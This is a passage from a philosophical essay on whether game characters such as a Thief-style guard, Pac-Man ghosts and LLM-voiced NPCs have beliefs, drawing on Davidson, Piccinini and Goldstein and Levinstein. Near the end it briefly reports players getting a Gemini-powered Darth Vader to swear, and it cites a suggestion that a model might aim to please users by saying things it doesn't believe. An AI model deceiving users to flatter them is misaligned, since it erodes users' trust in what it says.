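A programmer could bring the guard closer to thinking. Each time the guard found a tile empty, the controller could add one to a count of failed searches, and after five failures in ten searches it could make the confidence fall twice as fast. The guard would then have a record about its own records. But a printer that counts its paper jams has something similar, and Davidson would presumably not count either as thinking.

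Small children are a problem for Davidson's argument that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Stich notes that toddlers can agree with a statement they believe, but often can't answer the question "Do you believe that?" A two-year-old who looks for her toy in the wrong box seems to believe it is there, even if she lacks the concept of belief. Davidson's example also shows at most that surprise requires this concept. He still needs to show that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of that sort of surprise.

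### A guard that keeps track of the thief's beliefs

Some programmers have tried to build characters that use information about what others believe. Witzel, Zvesper and Kennerly (2008), in *Explicit Knowledge Programming for Computer Games*, looked for commercial games that did this and found no mention of any. They repeat a story from the testing of *The Elder Scrolls: Oblivion* (2006). The testers gave one character a rake and the goal of raking leaves, and another a broom and the goal of sweeping paths. When the testers swapped the tools, one character killed the other to get the tool it needed. Neither had any way to use the fact that the other wanted to swap.

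The same researchers then wrote a program for a guard based on those in *Thief*. In the original game, a player can lure a guard by shooting an arrow at a wall, because the guard goes to investigate the noise. In Kennerly, Witzel and Zvesper, in *Thief Belief*, the guard's behaviour depends on what the program represents him as believing, including what he believes about the thief's beliefs. These are three of the cases:

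| What has happened | What the guard believes about the thief | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| The guard has seen the thief from behind | The thief doesn't know that a guard is there | Ambushes him |
| The guard has whistled and then seen the thief from behind | The thief knows about the guard but thinks the guard hasn't noticed him | Attacks or raises the alarm without being obvious about it |
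| They have come face to face | Each knows that the other knows | Raises the alarm, or attacks if it is already ringing |

In the second case, the guard represents the thief as having a false belief and exploits it. The guard can also be wrong about the thief, because the program never has either character consider that the other may have seen him from behind. So if the thief sees the guard's back and then steps on a twig, the guard prepares an ambush without realising that the thief already knows he is there.

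Witzel and colleagues say that children develop the ability to represent other people's beliefs at about the age of four. A game character that showed this ability with a few rules would seem to be ahead of a three-year-old, which is hard to accept, but the character's ability is extremely narrow. The whole model has fourteen states, and the program stores the current one, which determines what the guard and the thief believe about each other. The program can represent the thief as wrong only about who is there and who has noticed whom.

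The guard also never finds out that he was wrong. Kennerly and colleagues left out any method for revising beliefs because their guard and thief cannot notice their own false beliefs. The guard can therefore represent the thief's mistake but not his own, and Davidson's coin example depends on noticing one's own mistake.

The researchers planned a pilot study with twelve players to see whether such a guard would be more fun to deceive. The answer doesn't depend on whether the guard literally believes anything.

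### Having something at stake

John Haugeland complained in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding even a simple story can depend on caring about things like guilt, respect or danger, and that a being can care about these only if it cares about its own life and what sort of person it is. A program that cares about nothing could arrange the story's words correctly but wouldn't understand what the story was about.

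In a 2022 paper, Piccinini gives a less demanding account of what is at stake for a living thing. Organisms have to work to survive, develop, reproduce and help others, and a population whose members don't succeed at least some of the time eventually dies out. For these reasons, he calls these activities *goals* in a minimal sense. A dog that misjudges a jump may break its leg.

Piccinini connects this with the problem of matching symbols to their meanings. A computer that has stored "there is a dog" should conclude that there is a barking animal, not a meowing one. In an ordinary computer, the programmer makes sure of this, because she knows what the symbols mean. A brain has no programmer, so he thinks it has to learn the matching.

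A failed search has no later effects on the guard. Shooting a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* stops that soldier, but the program can run the same code for another one in the next room. The creature in *Black & White* does change when its owner slaps it, but the program treats the slap as a low score rather than an injury it has to recover from.

A programmer could give each guard an energy level that falls every second and rises when the guard catches an intruder. The program would delete any guard whose energy reached zero and copy any guard that caught three intruders. If every guard kept failing, there would soon be none left. The guards would then meet something close to Piccinini's minimal condition, yet few people would conclude that they now cared about anything, or that their existing position records had become thoughts. Piccinini could reply that the guards are still unlike organisms, whose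 parts constantly work to maintain one another.

People can also think when nothing is at stake. Someone lying in bed may wonder whether the number of stars is odd or even, without caring about the answer. Haugeland could reply that she is a thinker only because she cares about other things. But it's not clear why caring about other things would explain how she can think about stars. Having something at stake better explains why mistakes matter to a creature than why its states are thoughts.

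### The marks applied to the five designs

The entries below use the versions of the characters described earlier, with the guard that has only one record.

| Mark | *Pac-Man* ghost | Warehouse guard | *F.E.A.R.* soldier | Duncan | *Black & White* creature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombines ideas | No: it stores no earlier facts about Pac-Man | No: it stores one thing and its position | Partly: its memory has slots, but the planner's list is fixed | Partly: it can put each object in any cell, but stores little else | Partly: it combines properties of food, but only ones programmers supplied |
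| Uses one fact for many purposes | No: it uses Pac-Man's tile only to steer | No: only the walking routine uses the record | Partly: it can use an enemy's position to aim or find a route | Slightly: the map guides his search and changes his face | No: lessons about food affect only what it eats |
| Supposes what is not so | Barely: it compares the next few tiles | Only if it compares routes on a stored map | Yes: the planner tries out actions | No: every place on the map is a guess about the real sheep | Barely: it predicts the result of a meal it hasn't eaten |
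| Revises for reasons | No: it has no record to revise | Barely: an empty tile deletes the record | Partly: a failed route leads it to store that the door is blocked | Yes, if calculation is enough: what he sees changes the probabilities | Partly: new feedback changes its predictions |
| Grasps that a belief can be false | No | No: it deletes the record without marking it as wrong | No: it only replaces old facts | No: his surprise is a number that changes his face | No: it stores results and not its own errors |
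| Has something at stake | No: failure changes nothing | No: the next chase goes the same way | No: it takes cover because Orkin set the costs that way | No: he has no needs that a sheep would meet | Barely: slaps change it but do it no harm |

Recombining ideas, using a fact for many purposes and revising for reasons all come in degrees. A programmer can improve a character's ability to do each of them a few lines of code at a time, and each improvement makes the character's model more complex. None of these abilities marks a point where modelling becomes thinking. They may still matter a great deal to whether the character thinks, just as the number of hairs matters to baldness although no exact number marks where it starts.

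The ability to suppose something false draws a clearer line, because a program either keeps its imagined situations separate from its stored facts or it doesn't. But it puts the satnav on the same side as the manager. Anyone who finds that absurd can't use this line to separate thinking from internal modelling, although a creature that couldn't suppose anything would certainly lack an important part of human thinking.

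The best candidate for a difference in kind is Davidson's condition that a thinker must be able to treat its own beliefs as possibly false. The guard that models the thief doesn't do this, and a guard that counts its failed searches does it only in a very weak sense. But the condition also excludes dogs and toddlers, who can't reflect on their beliefs. If a toddler who looks in the wrong box is thinking, the condition is too strict.

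### Characters that run on language models

In May 2025, Epic Games added a version of Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that players could talk to aloud. Google's Gemini model produced his replies, and software from ElevenLabs turned them into speech. Players could ask him about almost anything, and some quickly got him to swear. Epic then changed the system to prevent this.

Such a character is far better than the guard at recombining ideas, at least in conversation. A player can ask it to suppose that the crates are angry and then ask what they might do. If she tells it that her brother is hiding in the stairwell, it can use this to make a joke, a threat or an excuse. It can also take back a statement when she corrects it. These abilities leave open whether the character has beliefs behind its words.

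Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two, asking whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first, arguing that the models meet conditions from several theories of representation: their internal states carry information, affect the models' output, support reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and result from selection.

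Li and colleagues trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe to classify each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty, using only the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

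Memory of past games doesn't seem to explain this. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left out of the training data all the games that began with a particular one of these moves, the model did just as well in those games as in the rest. Nobody set aside places in Othello-GPT for the squares, the way the guard's programmer set aside a place in memory for the intruder's position.

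Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about action. They think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing a goal by whatever means are available. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Or the model might have one stable goal behind its varying behavior, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

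Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss agents that use language models to carry out long tasks, such as programming. These agents divide a job into steps, test their work and try something else when a plan fails, which looks a lot like acting on beliefs and desires. But users set the agents' goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein say that current agents start each session without lasting memories. Training also seems to leave the agents with mixed tendencies that may not form a single set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question about action is still open.

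Helton's argument is less of a threat. Ordinary use doesn't change the stored weights that hold what a model learned in training, so one might think the model can't change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can still learn from what someone tells it during a conversation. It may lose the information afterwards, but people forget things too.

The simple guard has almost the opposite strengths. If its record contains (12, 7), it goes to (12, 7), however Nadia words her insults. We can say exactly what it will do in every situation the program allows. But it has hardly any concepts. It also shares two of the weaknesses that Goldstein and Levinstein find in agents, because a programmer set its goal and it keeps no memory of earlier chases. Its stability is also easy to achieve, because it has only one thing to do.

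Combining the two designs wouldn't automatically combine their strengths. Suppose a studio gives the warehouse guard a language model for its speech but leaves its controller alone. Because the model can't read the record, the guard might shout that the thief must be in the office while walking to the crates. The studio could fix this by adding the record to the model's input text. The guard would then say "He's behind the crates" and go there. But if Nadia pointed out the open window and the guard replied that the thief must have escaped, it would still search the crates, unless the studio also let the model's conclusions change the record.
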